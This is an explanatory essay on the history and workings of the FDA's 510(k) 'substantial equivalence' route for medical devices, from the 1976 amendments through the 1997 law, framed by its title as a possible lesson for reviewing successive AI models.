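# Medical device clearance under section 510(k): why a notification rule lasted, and what it suggests for the review of successive AI models

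## How the United States reviews medical devices before sale

Under the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether most new medical devices of moderate or high risk may go on sale. Most of the devices that FDA reviews reach the market through premarket notification, commonly called 510(k) after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A company that takes this route has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, instead of proving from scratch that the new device is safe and effective.

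Critics see judging a new device against an earlier one as a loophole, while defenders see it as the only practical way to handle thousands of mostly modest new products a year. The dispute now matters outside medicine too, because some rules for artificial intelligence also judge new products this way.

### Three classes of risk

The legal term "medical device" covers tongue depressors, pregnancy tests and pacemakers. To handle this variety, FDA sorts devices into types, each with its own regulation, and assigns each type to one of three classes. By 2014 there were more than 1,800 such regulations, according to *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro 2014), a lawyer's defense of the 510(k) route.

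An elastic bandage is in Class I, the low-risk class. Its maker must meet the law's general controls: register the factory, list the product with FDA, follow good manufacturing practice and report certain injuries and malfunctions. A powered wheelchair is in Class II, the moderate-risk class, for which FDA may add special controls such as a performance standard, a patient registry or guidance on testing. In 2016 only 15% of Class II device types had any, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*.

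A replacement heart valve is a Class III device. A device belongs in this class if too little is known to write controls that would make it reasonably safe and effective, and it either sustains life, is very important in preventing impaired health, or poses a potentially unreasonable risk of injury.

A new device starts in Class III by default, however harmless it looks, unless it belongs to a type that FDA has already placed in Class I or II. When FDA clears a 510(k), it therefore both allows the company to sell the device and puts it in the same class as the older device it was compared with.

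### The routes to market

Most Class I types and some Class II types are exempt from review. The company registers, lists the device and starts selling.

For most other Class II devices, the company files a 510(k) at least 90 days before it plans to sell the device. Although this is called a notification, the company must wait for FDA's order, known as a clearance, before selling. The average filing now runs to more than 1,000 pages, over twice the 2009 average, according to FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*.

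Premarket approval (PMA) is the strict route, meant for Class III devices. The company must supply evidence that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective. Approval typically requires a clinical trial, a review by a panel of outside advisers and an inspection of the factory.

Some devices are new in kind but not very dangerous. They have no existing device to be equivalent to, and a full PMA would be out of proportion to their risk. De Novo classification covers these devices. FDA weighs the new device's probable benefits and risks, and if general or special controls are enough, it creates a new Class I or Class II type. Competitors can then file 510(k)s that compare their own products with the original device. A small program, the humanitarian device exemption, covers devices that treat rare conditions.

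### The equivalence test, step by step

Congress wrote the definition of substantial equivalence into law in 1990. FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the current guidance, explains how staff apply it. The reviewer works through a fixed series of questions. Suppose a company has designed a home blood pressure cuff that works like those already sold in pharmacies but uses new software to turn the pressure signal into a reading.

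1. **Is there a legally marketed device to compare it with?** This earlier device is the predicate. The company picks an older cuff that FDA cleared some years ago. It could also have picked a device that came through De Novo, one that FDA had moved down from Class III, or a preamendments device, meaning a type on the market before 28 May 1976, provided FDA does not require a PMA for it. A device is ruled out if FDA has taken it off the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded.

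2. **Do the two have the same intended use?** FDA judges this mainly from the proposed labeling. Both cuffs take occasional readings from adults at home, so the answer is yes. If the company wanted to sell its cuff for infants, or for continuous monitoring, FDA would look harder. Such a change is fatal only when it raises a safety or effectiveness issue that a comparison with the old cuff cannot settle.

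3. **Do they have the same technology?** FDA compares materials, design, energy source and other features, including software. If nothing significant has changed, the review ends here and FDA clears the device. The new software is a significant change, so the review goes on.

4. **Does the difference raise different questions of safety and effectiveness?** A different question is one that did not apply to the predicate and that points to a significant concern. Whether the reading is accurate is a question one would ask of any cuff, so this device passes. FDA's guidance gives an example that fails: a tool that dissects embryos with electrical energy, such as a laser, where the predicate did it mechanically. Heat might harm the embryo, and nobody had needed to consider heat before.

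5. **Are the tests sound, and do the results show equivalence?** Laboratory measurements are often enough. Here they may not be, because the software interprets a patient's physiology, and FDA mentions blood pressure cuffs as a case where it may want tests on actual patients. If the new cuff proves as accurate as the old one, FDA clears it into Class II.

A company must rely on a single predicate for the first four questions. It may not take the intended use from one product and the technology from another with a different use, a practice called splitting predicates. If a filing fails only because the data are insufficient, the company can refile with better data. If it fails because the device has no predicate, has a different intended use, or raises different questions of safety or effectiveness, the device stays in Class III and needs a De Novo request or a PMA.

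FDA seldom rejects a device because its different technology raises different concerns, and in the 2014 guidance it attributed only about 10% of its refusals to a new intended use. Its main device review office was asking for clinical data in fewer than 10% of filings. These figures make the test look permissive, but a high pass rate is weak evidence by itself because companies mostly file when they expect to succeed. In 2015 FDA found 85% of the 510(k)s it accepted for review substantially equivalent, while the approval rate for PMAs that year was 98%, according to the Congressional Research Service.

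A more telling weakness is that the company chooses the predicate, and it need not choose the best device available or even one that is still on sale. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) reports an FDA estimate that 29% of cleared devices had never reached the market or had since left it. Nearly all of them could still be used as predicates. FDA can prevent this use of a device by moving its type up to Class III. It has removed 1,758 devices from use as predicates since 1976, most of them since 2012.

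### What approval establishes and what clearance establishes

In a PMA review, FDA asks whether a device is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use, while in a 510(k) review it asks whether the device is as safe and effective as another one. A 510(k) finding is therefore only as informative as what people know about the other device.

The Institute of Medicine, which reviewed the 510(k) program at FDA's request, thought that comparing a new device with an earlier one was often not enough. When FDA sorted the devices already on the market in 1976 into classes, its advisory panels considered the risks of each type, but neither the panels nor the agency assessed the clinical safety or effectiveness of individual products. FDA then cleared later devices by comparing them with those products, and still later devices by comparing them with ones it had already cleared. The Institute's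 committee concluded that a clearance was not a finding that the device was safe or effective.

Shapiro rejects this. He reads the law as allowing FDA to place a type of device in Class I or Class II only if the controls for that class give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. A 510(k) review then confirms that a new product belongs to the type and that its new features do no harm, so the same assurance applies to that product. FDA takes much the same view, and says that it relies in part on its earlier determination about the predicate.

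The two sides largely agree about what reviewers do, but disagree about whether a judgment on a whole type of device, based partly on experience of its use, can replace evidence about a particular product. For bandages and blood pressure cuffs it probably can. Even the Institute of Medicine committee, which wanted Congress to replace the 510(k) route, saw no public health crisis and accepted that long clinical use gives some confidence. The inference is weaker for an implant whose faults take years to appear.

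### Shares, fees and waiting times

About a third of medical devices enter the market through 510(k), though the share depends on what one counts. Companies listed 50,189 devices with FDA in fiscal years 2003 to 2007. The Institute of Medicine reports that 67% of these were exempt from review, 31% had come through 510(k), 1% through PMA and 1% through other programs. By fiscal 2016, the exempt share was 63% and the 510(k) share was 35%.

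It is also right to say 98%, if one leaves out the exempt devices and counts the decisions FDA makes in a year. Shapiro arrives at that figure, citing 2,895 clearances against 44 approvals in fiscal 2013. The consultancy Emergo by UL searched FDA's records for 2025 and found 3,238 clearances, 27 De Novo authorizations, 41 original approvals and one humanitarian exemption, which again makes 98%. (The older listing data would give about 94%, or 31 out of 33, because they count listed devices and not a year's decisions.)

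The 98% figure includes significant changes to cleared devices, for which companies file another 510(k), but it leaves out changes to approved devices, for which they file a supplement to the PMA. FDA authorized 2,210 of those supplements in 2025, and including them lowers the 510(k) share to about 59%. High-risk devices take up far more of FDA's attention than one would expect from 41 approvals.

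The count for 2026 looks similar. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported 1,669 clearances, 14 De Novo classifications and 23 premarket approvals in the first half of the year.

The routes differ greatly in price. The fees below come from the schedule in FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The time goals come from FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

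| Route | Standard fee | FDA's goal for a decision | Authorized in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $28,653 | 90 days | 3,238 |
| De Novo | $191,020 | 150 days | 27 |
| PMA (original) | $636,732 | 180 days, or 320 with an advisory committee | 41 |

Qualifying small businesses pay a quarter of these amounts. The fee for a PMA is about 22 times the fee for a 510(k), not including the cost of a clinical trial. The De Novo fee is nearly seven times the 510(k) fee, so the first company to introduce a new type of device pays more than its competitors, which can then file a 510(k) based on that device.

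The goals in the table count only the days when FDA is reviewing a filing, and FDA usually meets them. Companies wait longer because the count excludes the time they spend answering FDA's questions. FDA and the industry also share a goal for average total time, which for fiscal 2025 was 112 days for a 510(k) and 285 for a PMA. The actual averages in the first half of 2026 were about 156 and 599 days, according to an analysis by the firm BTIG reported in MedTech Dive. A few very slow cases inflated the PMA figure, which had been about 402 days the year before. Even compared with 402 days, a company that can find a predicate gets a decision about eight months sooner.

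### What a weak equilibrium would be

A weak equilibrium is light oversight that stays in place because no one able to change it expects to gain enough by doing so. Section 510(k) does not obviously fit this description.

The 510(k) route is weak if it allows serious harm that a stricter but still practicable review would have prevented, and if preventing that harm would have justified the added burden. Requiring less proof than premarket approval (PMA) does not by itself make the route weak, since a blood pressure cuff does not need the kind of trial a heart valve does. FDA argues that more oversight than a device's risk calls for would delay patients' access and divert its staff from high-risk and novel products.

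To be an equilibrium, the rule would also have to be stable. Congress, FDA and the companies would each have to find that they do better, or at least no worse, by leaving it roughly as it is, even after patients are hurt and official reports recommend change. The rule's age alone doesn't show this, because a rule can last for decades without being tested.

Finally, what the various parties stood to gain explains little about why the route lasted unless those actors had a choice. If FDA never had the money, staff or legal power to do anything else, the route lasted out of necessity. Shapiro comes close to saying this about the early years. In his view, Congress had imagined using premarket approval so widely that no agency could have managed it.

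## The 1976 law and the devices already on sale

Before 1976, FDA could act against most medical devices only once they were on sale. A 1938 law let it seize a dangerous or fraudulent device or take the maker to court, but FDA had to prove its case each time. One slimming device that sent electric shocks through the muscles could aggravate muscular and gastrointestinal disorders. Getting it off the market took five years and about half a million dollars, according to the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's report on its own bill, *Medical Device Amendments of 1975* (1975).

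New drugs, by contrast, had needed FDA's approval before sale since 1962, and a company had to show that its drug was safe and effective. The 1938 definitions of "drug" and "device" overlapped, so FDA began to treat some devices as drugs. Its most important victory came in 1969, when the Supreme Court agreed that Bacto-Unidisk was a drug. Bacto-Unidisk is a laboratory disc that shows which antibiotics work against a patient's bacteria, and it never touches the patient. FDA also classified contact lenses, pregnancy test kits and bone cement as drugs, according to the Institute of Medicine's *History of Medical-Device Legislation and Regulation in the United States* (2011).

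The ruling gave manufacturers more to gain from a device law. Without one, they could expect FDA to put more and more of their products through drug review, which was slow and expensive. At the Senate committee's hearings in 1973, the industry's spokesman said that manufacturers basically agreed with the main provisions of the committee's bill.

By then Congress also had a proposal to work from. In 1970 a government study group under Theodore Cooper, director of the National Heart and Lung Institute, had proposed sorting devices into three groups: those that would need review before sale, those that would have to meet a standard, and those exempt from both. The Cooper Committee had also searched the medical literature for injuries and found about 10,000, of which 731 were fatal. Heart valves accounted for 512 of the deaths, pacemakers for 89 and intrauterine devices (IUDs), a form of contraception,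 for 10. IUDs accounted for 8,000 of the injuries. These figures showed that devices could do serious harm, but not how often, because the committee counted published cases and not the patients who used each device.

Two product failures then made the subject more urgent. In 1973 some General Electric pacemaker leads failed, killing heart patients in Florida, as James O'Reilly recalls in *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?* (2019). Paul Rogers, a Florida Democrat, chaired the House health subcommittee, which investigated what General Electric had known and when. O'Reilly was a young lawyer at Procter & Gamble when he joined the device industry's negotiating team in 1975. He puts the Cooper Committee's death count at 751, citing the House report on the bill.

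The Dalkon Shield, an IUD, went on sale in late 1970, and two million American women used it. By 1975 there were reports of at least 16 deaths and 25 miscarriages. An Army doctor had already told the Senate committee that he could make an IUD out of a paperclip and insert it in women without informing FDA. At a hearing in January 1975, every witness, including the head of FDA, testified that a device law could have prevented many of the deaths linked to the Shield.

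The Senate passed its bill in 1974 and again in 1975. The House followed in March 1976, and President Ford signed the Medical Device Amendments on 28 May.

### Three earlier deadlines

The Cooper Committee had not addressed what to do about devices that doctors were already using. FDA had inventoried some 8,000 of them. Taking them all off the market until FDA had reviewed them would have deprived patients of treatments they depended on.

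Leaving them on sale raised further difficulties, which the Institute of Medicine sets out in its history. If only the old products may stay on sale during the review, their makers have a monopoly and a reason to drag the review out. If competitors may sell similar products, the technology spreads before anyone has assessed it. And if the review has no deadline, a temporary exception can turn into permanent grandfathering, in which old products stay on sale without ever meeting the new requirement. (The EU later had to settle the same matter for AI models already on sale.)

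Congress had faced this problem three times in recent memory. Peter Barton Hutt, FDA's chief counsel from 1971 to 1975 and a drafter of the device law, reviewed the precedents in a talk published in the Institute of Medicine's *Legislative History of the Medical Device Amendments of 1976* (2010).

The food additives law of 1958 gave makers of additives already in use three years to get FDA approval. FDA was then a small agency with a budget of less than $70 million, and neither it nor the companies could do the work in time. Congress had to pass two more laws to extend the deadline.

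In 1960 Congress tried a more lenient version for color additives. Companies had two and a half years, but FDA could extend the deadline without limit. Fifty years later some of these colors were still on the market without approval. Hutt did not think endless extensions were a workable solution.

The 1962 drug law introduced a requirement that drugs be effective. Some older drugs were exempt, and others could stay on sale until FDA had reviewed the evidence that they worked. FDA had to review 8,000 applications, and it still had not made a final decision on 20 products when Hutt spoke in 2010.

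Early device bills repeated the pattern. President Kennedy's 1962 bill allowed 18 months to approve existing devices, and FDA could extend this to 30. A later House bill allowed 30 months, extendable to 60, and the Senate's bill allowed up to five years. Hutt thought such deadlines unrealistic for an agency with FDA's resources. He also objected that the Senate's version would give the makers of existing devices a five-year monopoly.

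So the drafters set no deadline for FDA to review the old devices. Hutt presents this as a lesson from experience, while O'Reilly, looking back, counts it among the drafting team's failings. The precedents support O'Reilly at least as well as Hutt. The drug review was very slow, but it settled nearly all its cases. The color additives law, which let FDA postpone indefinitely, is closest to what the drafters wrote in 1976, and Hutt himself thought that approach unworkable.

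The Medical Device Amendments of 1976, as Congress passed them, set some time limits but no date by which FDA had to issue the regulation requiring approval for each old high-risk (Class III) type of device. Expert panels had one year from the first funding to recommend a class for every old type, though FDA did not finish classifying them until 1988. Once FDA had put an old type in Class III, its makers had at least 30 months before selling without an approval could break the law. FDA could set its own priorities for issuing the regulations, and until it acted the devices stayed on sale, some metal hip implants for decades.

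### What section 510(k) was for

As Congress passed it, section 510(k) was a single sentence in the part of the law on registering factories and listing products. A company had to report to FDA at least 90 days before it first sold a device. It had to state the device's class, or explain why it thought the device had none, and describe what it had done to meet any performance standard or approval requirement that applied. The section did not require evidence of safety or provide for FDA to make a decision.

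Hutt says the purpose was to let FDA know about every device on the market, so that it could set priorities and decide how strictly to regulate each type. He considers "the 510(k) process" something of a misnomer, because section 513, not section 510(k), requires FDA to classify devices by risk and benefit.

Section 513 also requires a new device to start in Class III, and in 1976 it provided two ways out. The company could petition FDA to move the device to Class I or II, or the device could be substantially equivalent to one of a type that was on sale before the Act or that FDA had since placed in Class I or II.

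Suppose two companies each wanted to sell a new artificial heart valve in 1977. One had copied a valve from 1974. Because its valve was equivalent to the old one, it could go on sale on the same terms, until FDA called for approval applications for that type of valve and both the copier and the original maker had to apply. The other company had used a new material and a new mechanism, so it needed premarket approval before its first sale. This arrangement was fair to the copier because it faced the same requirements as the original maker. It is harder to justify medically, since FDA had not reviewed the 1974 valve either.

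The 90-day report connected the two sections. A company that wanted to keep its device out of Class III had to give its reasons, and the obvious reason was that the device resembled an older one. Companies therefore began to argue equivalence in their 510(k) reports, although the word "equivalence" does not appear in section 510(k).

The 1976 law might not have stopped the Dalkon Shield. The Cooper Committee had counted thousands of IUD injuries before the Shield went on sale, so its maker could have claimed equivalence to older IUDs. Much would have depended on how generously FDA interpreted "equivalence".

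The Institute of Medicine's *Key Medical-Device Legislative and Regulatory Actions* (2011) concludes that Congress designed the 510(k) process to assess how similar a new device was to older ones, not whether it was safe and effective. Hutt's account supports this conclusion for section 510(k) itself. It also gives some support to Shapiro's view that the assurance of safety comes from a device's class, because the drafters intended each class's controls to provide it. The weakness in 1976 was that FDA had not yet formally classified the old devices, so a new product could enter the market by being equivalent to a type that had no class.

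### From "not significantly different" to "substantially equivalent"

Hutt recalls that the draft allowed a new device onto the market if it was not "significantly different" from an existing one. The Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare still used similar language in March 1975, writing that devices which "significantly differ" from those already classified should come to FDA before sale. Hutt's only explanation for the change is that the drafters found the earlier phrase less than ideal.

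O'Reilly does not remember why the negotiators chose "substantially equivalent" but suspects that they borrowed it from patent law. Soon after the Act passed, patent lawyers worried that a company telling FDA its device was equivalent to an older one would seem to be admitting that its invention was not original. At their insistence, Rogers wrote to FDA to explain that the term had no such meaning.

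The Act did not define "substantially equivalent." The closest thing to a definition is a paragraph in House Report 94-853, the House committee's explanation of its bill, which the Institute of Medicine reprints. The committee did not want to limit equivalence to identical devices or extend it to every device with the same purpose. It wanted the term "construed narrowly where necessary to assure the safety and effectiveness of a device," and less narrowly where the differences did not relate to safety or effectiveness. The committee thought that differences in materials, design or energy source did matter, and that a device with such differences belonged in Class III. Copies of old devices, and devices whose variations did not matter to safety and effectiveness, did not necessarily belong there.

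This test is much stricter than the one FDA applies today. When a device has a new material or energy source, FDA now asks further questions and usually clears it. Under the committee's test, a blood pressure cuff with new software for calculating the result would probably have gone into Class III, because the software affects the accuracy of the result.

The Institute of Medicine calls the paragraph ambiguous at best. It doesn't make clear how much technical change is allowed, but it is hard to read as an endorsement of large changes. FDA nevertheless later accepted many such changes and let companies connect a new device to a pre-1976 one through a chain of intermediate products.

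### Two accounts of the drafting

Hutt and O'Reilly were recalling events more than thirty years old, Hutt from FDA's side and O'Reilly from industry's. Hutt describes rewriting the bill over two months with two House staff members and a representative of the drug manufacturers' association. O'Reilly describes an industry team bargaining with officials and congressional staff over how to keep devices away from anything like drug review. As he remembers it, the negotiators could have FDA either compare a new ordinary device with an existing one or screen it for some measure of safety and efficacy, and industry preferred the comparison.

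He insists that his team saw equivalence as a temporary measure, suitable for products close to those already on sale. The team expected companies with newer designs to petition for reclassification, and FDA to handle the petitions quickly. The model for this plan was a review of nonprescription drugs that Hutt had set up at FDA in 1972, in which expert panels wrote one standard for each category of drug.

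The flow of petitions O'Reilly expected did not come, and he blames Congress for failing to provide the money. Before the law passed, the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare had already noted that its bill authorized no new funds and that the administration would have to request about $14 million.

The Act also made petitions unattractive, so money cannot be the whole explanation. FDA had to consult a panel and could take up to 210 days to decide a petition. If the device was an implant, FDA had to refuse unless it found that Class III was unnecessary. A 510(k) report involved a 90-day wait and no panel, so a company with a plausible claim to equivalence had little reason to petition, even if FDA was well funded.

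Companies also had good reason to make their products count as old. A device qualified if it had entered interstate commerce for commercial distribution before the Act became law. In May 1976 O'Reilly arranged for Procter & Gamble's factory in Memphis to ship a few cases of disposable hospital gowns, drapes and other supplies to a warehouse 38 minutes away, across the state line in Mississippi. That made them preamendments devices, and the company did not have to notify FDA before selling them.

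The shipment was lawful, and hospital drapes are not dangerous. But the episode weakens the argument that old devices had been proven in use, because a device could qualify as old, and serve as a standard of comparison for later ones, before any patient had used it.

O'Reilly and Hutt disagree most clearly about what happened if FDA stayed silent for 90 days. O'Reilly writes that the law then deemed the device cleared, and that on day 91 it counted as sufficiently safe and effective. Hutt writes that FDA had no authority to approve a 510(k) report, so its silence could not count as clearance. By his account, until 1990 a company simply submitted a report and put its product on the market.

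Hutt is closer to the statute's text. Section 510(k) required the company to report 90 days ahead and gave FDA's silence no legal effect. O'Reilly is right about the practical result, which the Institute of Medicine confirms: if FDA did not respond in time, the company could start selling. But if the device was not in fact equivalent to an older one, section 513 still put it in Class III despite FDA's silence, and selling it without an approval was illegal. O'Reilly nearly concedes this when he writes that the smarter companies knew FDA could retract a deemed clearance if trouble arose.

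Their accounts also differ on how much discretion the law was meant to give FDA. Hutt says the drafters used general terms throughout to give the agency discretion. O'Reilly quotes Rogers as saying in 1981 that Congress had made the law specific to leave the agency less discretion. The Act supports each account in part. FDA could decide when to call in the old high-risk devices, and it had a good deal of room in deciding what counted as equivalent. It had much less freedom over procedure. To set one performance standard for a Class II device, for instance, it had to publish five notices. FDA could therefore put off the stricter measures, and using them would take a great deal of work.

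O'Reilly's description of equivalence as temporary fits only part of the Act. For high-risk device types, comparison with an old device was supposed to stop being enough once FDA called for approval applications. The Act set no such endpoint for Class I and Class II devices. Hutt's recollection fits these devices better. He says the drafters expected FDA to keep setting priorities and to revise its idea of equivalence over time. They gave FDA the power to do this but did not require it.

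## From stopgap to main route, 1976 to 1997

Congress expected FDA to control Class II devices through performance standards and Class III devices through premarket approval. It expected FDA to use the 90-day notice mainly to learn which devices were about to be marketed. Ten years later, FDA had written no performance standards and was using the notice to review almost every new device.

### Too few people for the tools Congress chose

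By 1987 FDA had put about 1,100 types of device in Class II, according to the Institute of Medicine. FDA estimated that each performance standard would take 40 staff-years to write and another 23 a year to enforce. Writing standards for all 1,100 types would therefore have taken 44,000 staff-years. FDA's device and radiation offices had the equivalent of 779 full-time staff in 1983, who would have needed about 56 years if they did nothing else. FDA based the estimate on its experience with radiation standards, but it had no reason to keep the figure low, since it was asking Congress to make the standards optional. Even if each standard had taken a tenth of that time to write, the job would have occupied the whole staff for more than five years.

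The work became harder in 1981, when President Reagan ordered agencies to show that the benefits of a new regulation outweighed its costs. The White House budget office would review major regulations before publication. FDA then decided to consider publicity, voluntary standards and other milder measures before starting work on any mandatory standard.

Premarket approval also took much more staff time. In 1987 FDA told Congress that reviewing a PMA took more than 1,200 staff hours on average, compared with about 20 for a 510(k). It was receiving about 100 PMAs and more than 5,000 510(k)s a year, so by these figures the two groups took about the same total staff time. Moving 1% of the 510(k)s to premarket approval would have required about 25 more employees, and the staff had been shrinking. Reclassification did not solve the problem, because it required a formal procedure for each type of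 device.

FDA therefore did not review most of the old Class III devices, while new versions kept coming to market. Between 1977 and 1982 it approved 128 Class III products through PMA. Another 1,007 went on sale as equivalent to old Class III devices whose safety FDA had not reviewed.

A House subcommittee that investigated in 1982 and 1983 rejected lack of money as an excuse and accused FDA of failing to carry out major parts of the law "through negligence, or by intention." Shapiro instead blames Congress for designing a scheme that no agency could have run. The staffing figures support Shapiro on performance standards. But they don't explain why FDA had used its power to notify doctors and patients of a dangerous device only three times in six years, since issuing a warning takes far less than 40 staff-years.

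### Piggybacking

By contrast, FDA could find a device equivalent with little effort. Companies filed 19,431 notifications through 1982, and FDA found the device not substantially equivalent in only 333 of them, or 1.7%.

FDA also stopped insisting on a direct comparison with a device from before 1976. For example, a company could bring an infusion pump to market in 1979 by comparing it with a pump a competitor was selling in 1975. In 1983, another company could compare its pump, which has electronic controls, with the 1979 model without comparing it directly with the 1975 one. People in the field called this "piggybacking" or "equivalence creep," and it produces a predicate chain. O'Reilly recalls that FDA's reviewers began accepting newer products as predicates soon after the law took effect.

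In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress, reported that FDA's own lawyers thought the Act did not authorize piggybacking. The office expected the practice to fade because new devices would become too different from their 1970s predecessors for companies to claim equivalence easily. Instead, FDA wrote a justification for the practice and continued it.

### The 1986 guidance, K86-3

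In its first eight years, the program had no standard format or set list of contents for a 510(k). FDA's *Premarket Notification Review Program*, a memorandum of June 1986 usually called K86-3, explained how reviewers should decide whether a device was equivalent. It stayed in force until FDA replaced it in July 2014, and most of today's equivalence test comes from it.

The memorandum quotes the House committee's 1976 paragraph, under which devices with new materials, designs or energy sources belonged in Class III. FDA argued against applying such rules mechanically, since it would make no sense to require premarket approval for a bedpan because its maker had changed the material. Even for implants, FDA thought, a rule about materials would cover too many devices, since titanium hips were stronger and less prone to corrosion than some of the steel ones sold before 1976. Reviewers would instead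 ask whether the new technology raised the same type of questions as the old and whether tests could answer them.

Electrocardiographs with a digital display passed this test. The question for both the old and the new machines was whether the display accurately showed the heart's electrical activity, and bench testing could answer it. A catheter for delivering drugs to the spinal canal resembled catheters for blood vessels but failed because it might injure the spinal cord. FDA also refused surgical suction devices that companies had relabeled for liposuction, because removing large amounts of fat might change the patient's metabolism.

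These decisions look sensible. The hip example is less reassuring, because laboratory tests can measure an implant's strength and corrosion but not how a patient's body will react to it over ten years.

FDA had an ingenious justification for chains. Under the 1976 Act, the only valid predicates were devices that predated it and later devices that FDA had moved down from Class III. FDA said it used a new device's similarity to a cleared device only as evidence that the new device was also equivalent to a true predicate. By this reasoning, if cleared device B is equivalent to predicate A, and new device C closely resembles B, then C is probably equivalent to A. FDA did not routinely require the company to find out what A was.

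Clearing a device by comparing it with an earlier one is reasonable for a step or two. It becomes less reasonable as the chain grows, because small differences between each device and the next can add up to a large difference between the first and the last.

### Audits and hearings, 1987 to 1990

Henry Waxman, who chaired the House health subcommittee, objected to the 1976 baseline. In a memorandum for a May 1987 hearing, he pointed out that a device introduced fifty years after the law would only have to be as safe and effective as one from before 1976. At the hearing, James Benson, deputy director of FDA's device center, confirmed that this was the test.

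Waxman also asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the program. According to GAO's *FDA's 510(k) Operations Could Be Improved* (1988), about 36,000 devices and modifications had gone on sale after FDA review since 1976, 94% of them through 510(k). FDA had called for approval applications for only 9 of roughly 150 old Class III types. GAO considered K86-3 generally adequate and consistent with a looser reading of the 1976 House report. But after examining more than 1,000 notifications, it could not tell whether reviewers were following the policy, because the files did not document their reasoning well enough.

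GAO advised Congress to make FDA compare new devices with ones currently on the market. As the law stood, FDA had to clear a device that performed as well as a 1975 product, even if other products on sale in 1988 worked better. The House passed a bill that year requiring a new device to be as safe and effective as comparable devices "currently sold in interstate commerce," but the Senate took no action.

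By 1989 FDA also wanted a new law. It feared that a court would reject its reading of "substantially equivalent" and force many new devices into premarket approval. That November Benson, by then acting commissioner, told Waxman's subcommittee that he welcomed a bill to write FDA's policy into the statute. In February 1990 another House subcommittee severely criticized FDA, at a hearing on the Björk-Shiley artificial heart valve, for not using the powers it already had. By November 1990 Congress had amended the device law.

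### The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990

Under the new Act a company could no longer treat FDA's silence as permission to sell its device and had to wait for a written order. The Act defined substantial equivalence largely as K86-3 had, and confirmed that FDA could ask for clinical data when a device's technology differed from its predicate's. It also let a company cite any legally marketed device as the predicate, so a chain of predicates no longer had to lead back to 1976, even in theory.

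Special controls replaced the mandatory performance standards for Class II, and FDA could choose which controls, if any, a type of device needed. This relieved FDA of an impossible task but left a contradiction in the law. General controls are by definition not enough for a Class II device, yet FDA could leave a Class II type with general controls alone.

Congress told FDA to set a schedule by December 1996 for requiring approval of the old Class III device types it did not move to a lower class, but again gave no date for finishing the work. In 2014 Shapiro counted about two dozen types still using the 510(k) route, including some metal-on-metal hips.

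The Act did more about devices already on sale. Hospitals and nursing homes had to report deaths and serious injuries, and makers of certain implants had to be able to trace the patients who received them. FDA gained the power to order recalls and to impose fines of up to $1 million per proceeding without going to court.

The Act both strengthened and entrenched the program. Individual reviews became stricter, and FDA was soon asking for clinical data in 15% of 510(k)s, up from 5%. Pressure from inside the agency also contributed, as an internal review had found that the clinical studies companies submitted often failed to meet basic scientific standards.

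But the Act also removed the legal doubt that might have forced Congress to rethink the route. Before 1990, a single court ruling could have ended piggybacking. After the Act, FDA could validly base each new clearance on an earlier one, even one it had granted by mistake. If FDA had cleared a device in 1985 that should have gone through premarket approval, it still had to clear equivalent devices in 2010 unless it moved the whole type to Class III.

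Congress could have had most of the benefit with less of this drawback. GAO's proposal and the House bill of 1988 would both have required companies to compare new devices with products currently on sale. The 1990 Act allowed this comparison but did not require it. Lack of money explains much of what FDA did before 1990, but not this decision, because Congress had a stricter standard available.

Shapiro argues that the 1990 Act finished turning 510(k) into a real review of safety and effectiveness. Yet in 1996, in *Medtronic v. Lohr*, a case about a pacemaker lead that FDA had cleared in 1982, the Supreme Court agreed with a lower court that the process was "focused on equivalence, not safety." Shapiro replies that the Court was describing the program as it stood in 1982. That reply is only partly convincing, because the government's brief in the case quoted the House report on the 1990 Act,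 which also stated that a finding of equivalence is not an approval of the device's safety and effectiveness.

The Institute of Medicine also says that FDA loosened the test after 1990. The statutory test is whether a device raises different questions, but FDA asked whether it raised different *types* of questions, which fewer devices do. However, FDA had already used the phrase "same type of questions" in K86-3, so it seems to have kept its old wording when Congress adopted stricter wording.

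### Which predicates remain valid

A device can no longer serve as a predicate if FDA removes it from the market, a court rules against it, or its whole type is moved to premarket approval. The law gives FDA no explicit power to rescind an individual clearance, but according to Shapiro it had rescinded about 100 by 2014 because of gross safety problems, procedural irregularities or fraudulent data. The company agreed in most of these cases.

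Other cleared devices stay available as predicates, including products that their makers dropped because of poor sales or never sold. A recalled product usually stays available too, because the exclusion covers removals that FDA initiates, and companies start almost all recalls themselves.

There is a case for allowing devices withdrawn for commercial reasons to remain predicates. Companies drop products for many reasons unrelated to safety. If dropping a product ended its use as a predicate, a company could also obstruct its competitors by discontinuing an old model. But a device may sell badly because doctors have found that it works badly, and the Institute of Medicine notes that nobody knows how often this is why a device is withdrawn.

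According to FDA's *Preamendment Status*, a company that relies on a device from before the 1976 law must have records showing that it labeled, promoted and distributed the device across state lines for a specific intended use.

### The 1997 law

Reviews slowed in the early 1990s. The average 510(k) review took 184 days in fiscal 1994, about twice the 90 days in the statute. The average fell to 110 days by fiscal 1996, but Congress was still dissatisfied. Republicans, who were generally more skeptical of regulation, had won both houses in November 1994. The FDA Modernization Act of 1997 mostly limited what FDA could ask of companies.

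The Act exempted most Class I devices from 510(k) and required FDA to identify Class II types that did not need it either. These exemptions are easy to defend, because reviewing simple, low-risk products takes time away from reviewing implants.

The "least burdensome" rule is harder to judge. FDA could now request only the information it needed to decide whether a device was equivalent, and it had to consider the least burdensome way for the company to show this. The rule did not formally change the standard for clearance, but it gave companies grounds to contest a request for data. Congress passed it partly out of concern that FDA was demanding too many clinical trials. The Act also barred FDA from withholding a clearance over a violation of manufacturing rules unless the violation was likely to create a serious risk to health.

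De Novo classification gave makers of fairly harmless devices with no predicate an alternative to premarket approval and the slow reclassification petition. Once FDA had found such a device not equivalent, the company could ask FDA to place it directly in Class I or II, and FDA had 60 days to decide. O'Reilly says reviewers had already been doing something similar informally, and regards De Novo as a light form of approval that the drafters of the 1976 law never intended.

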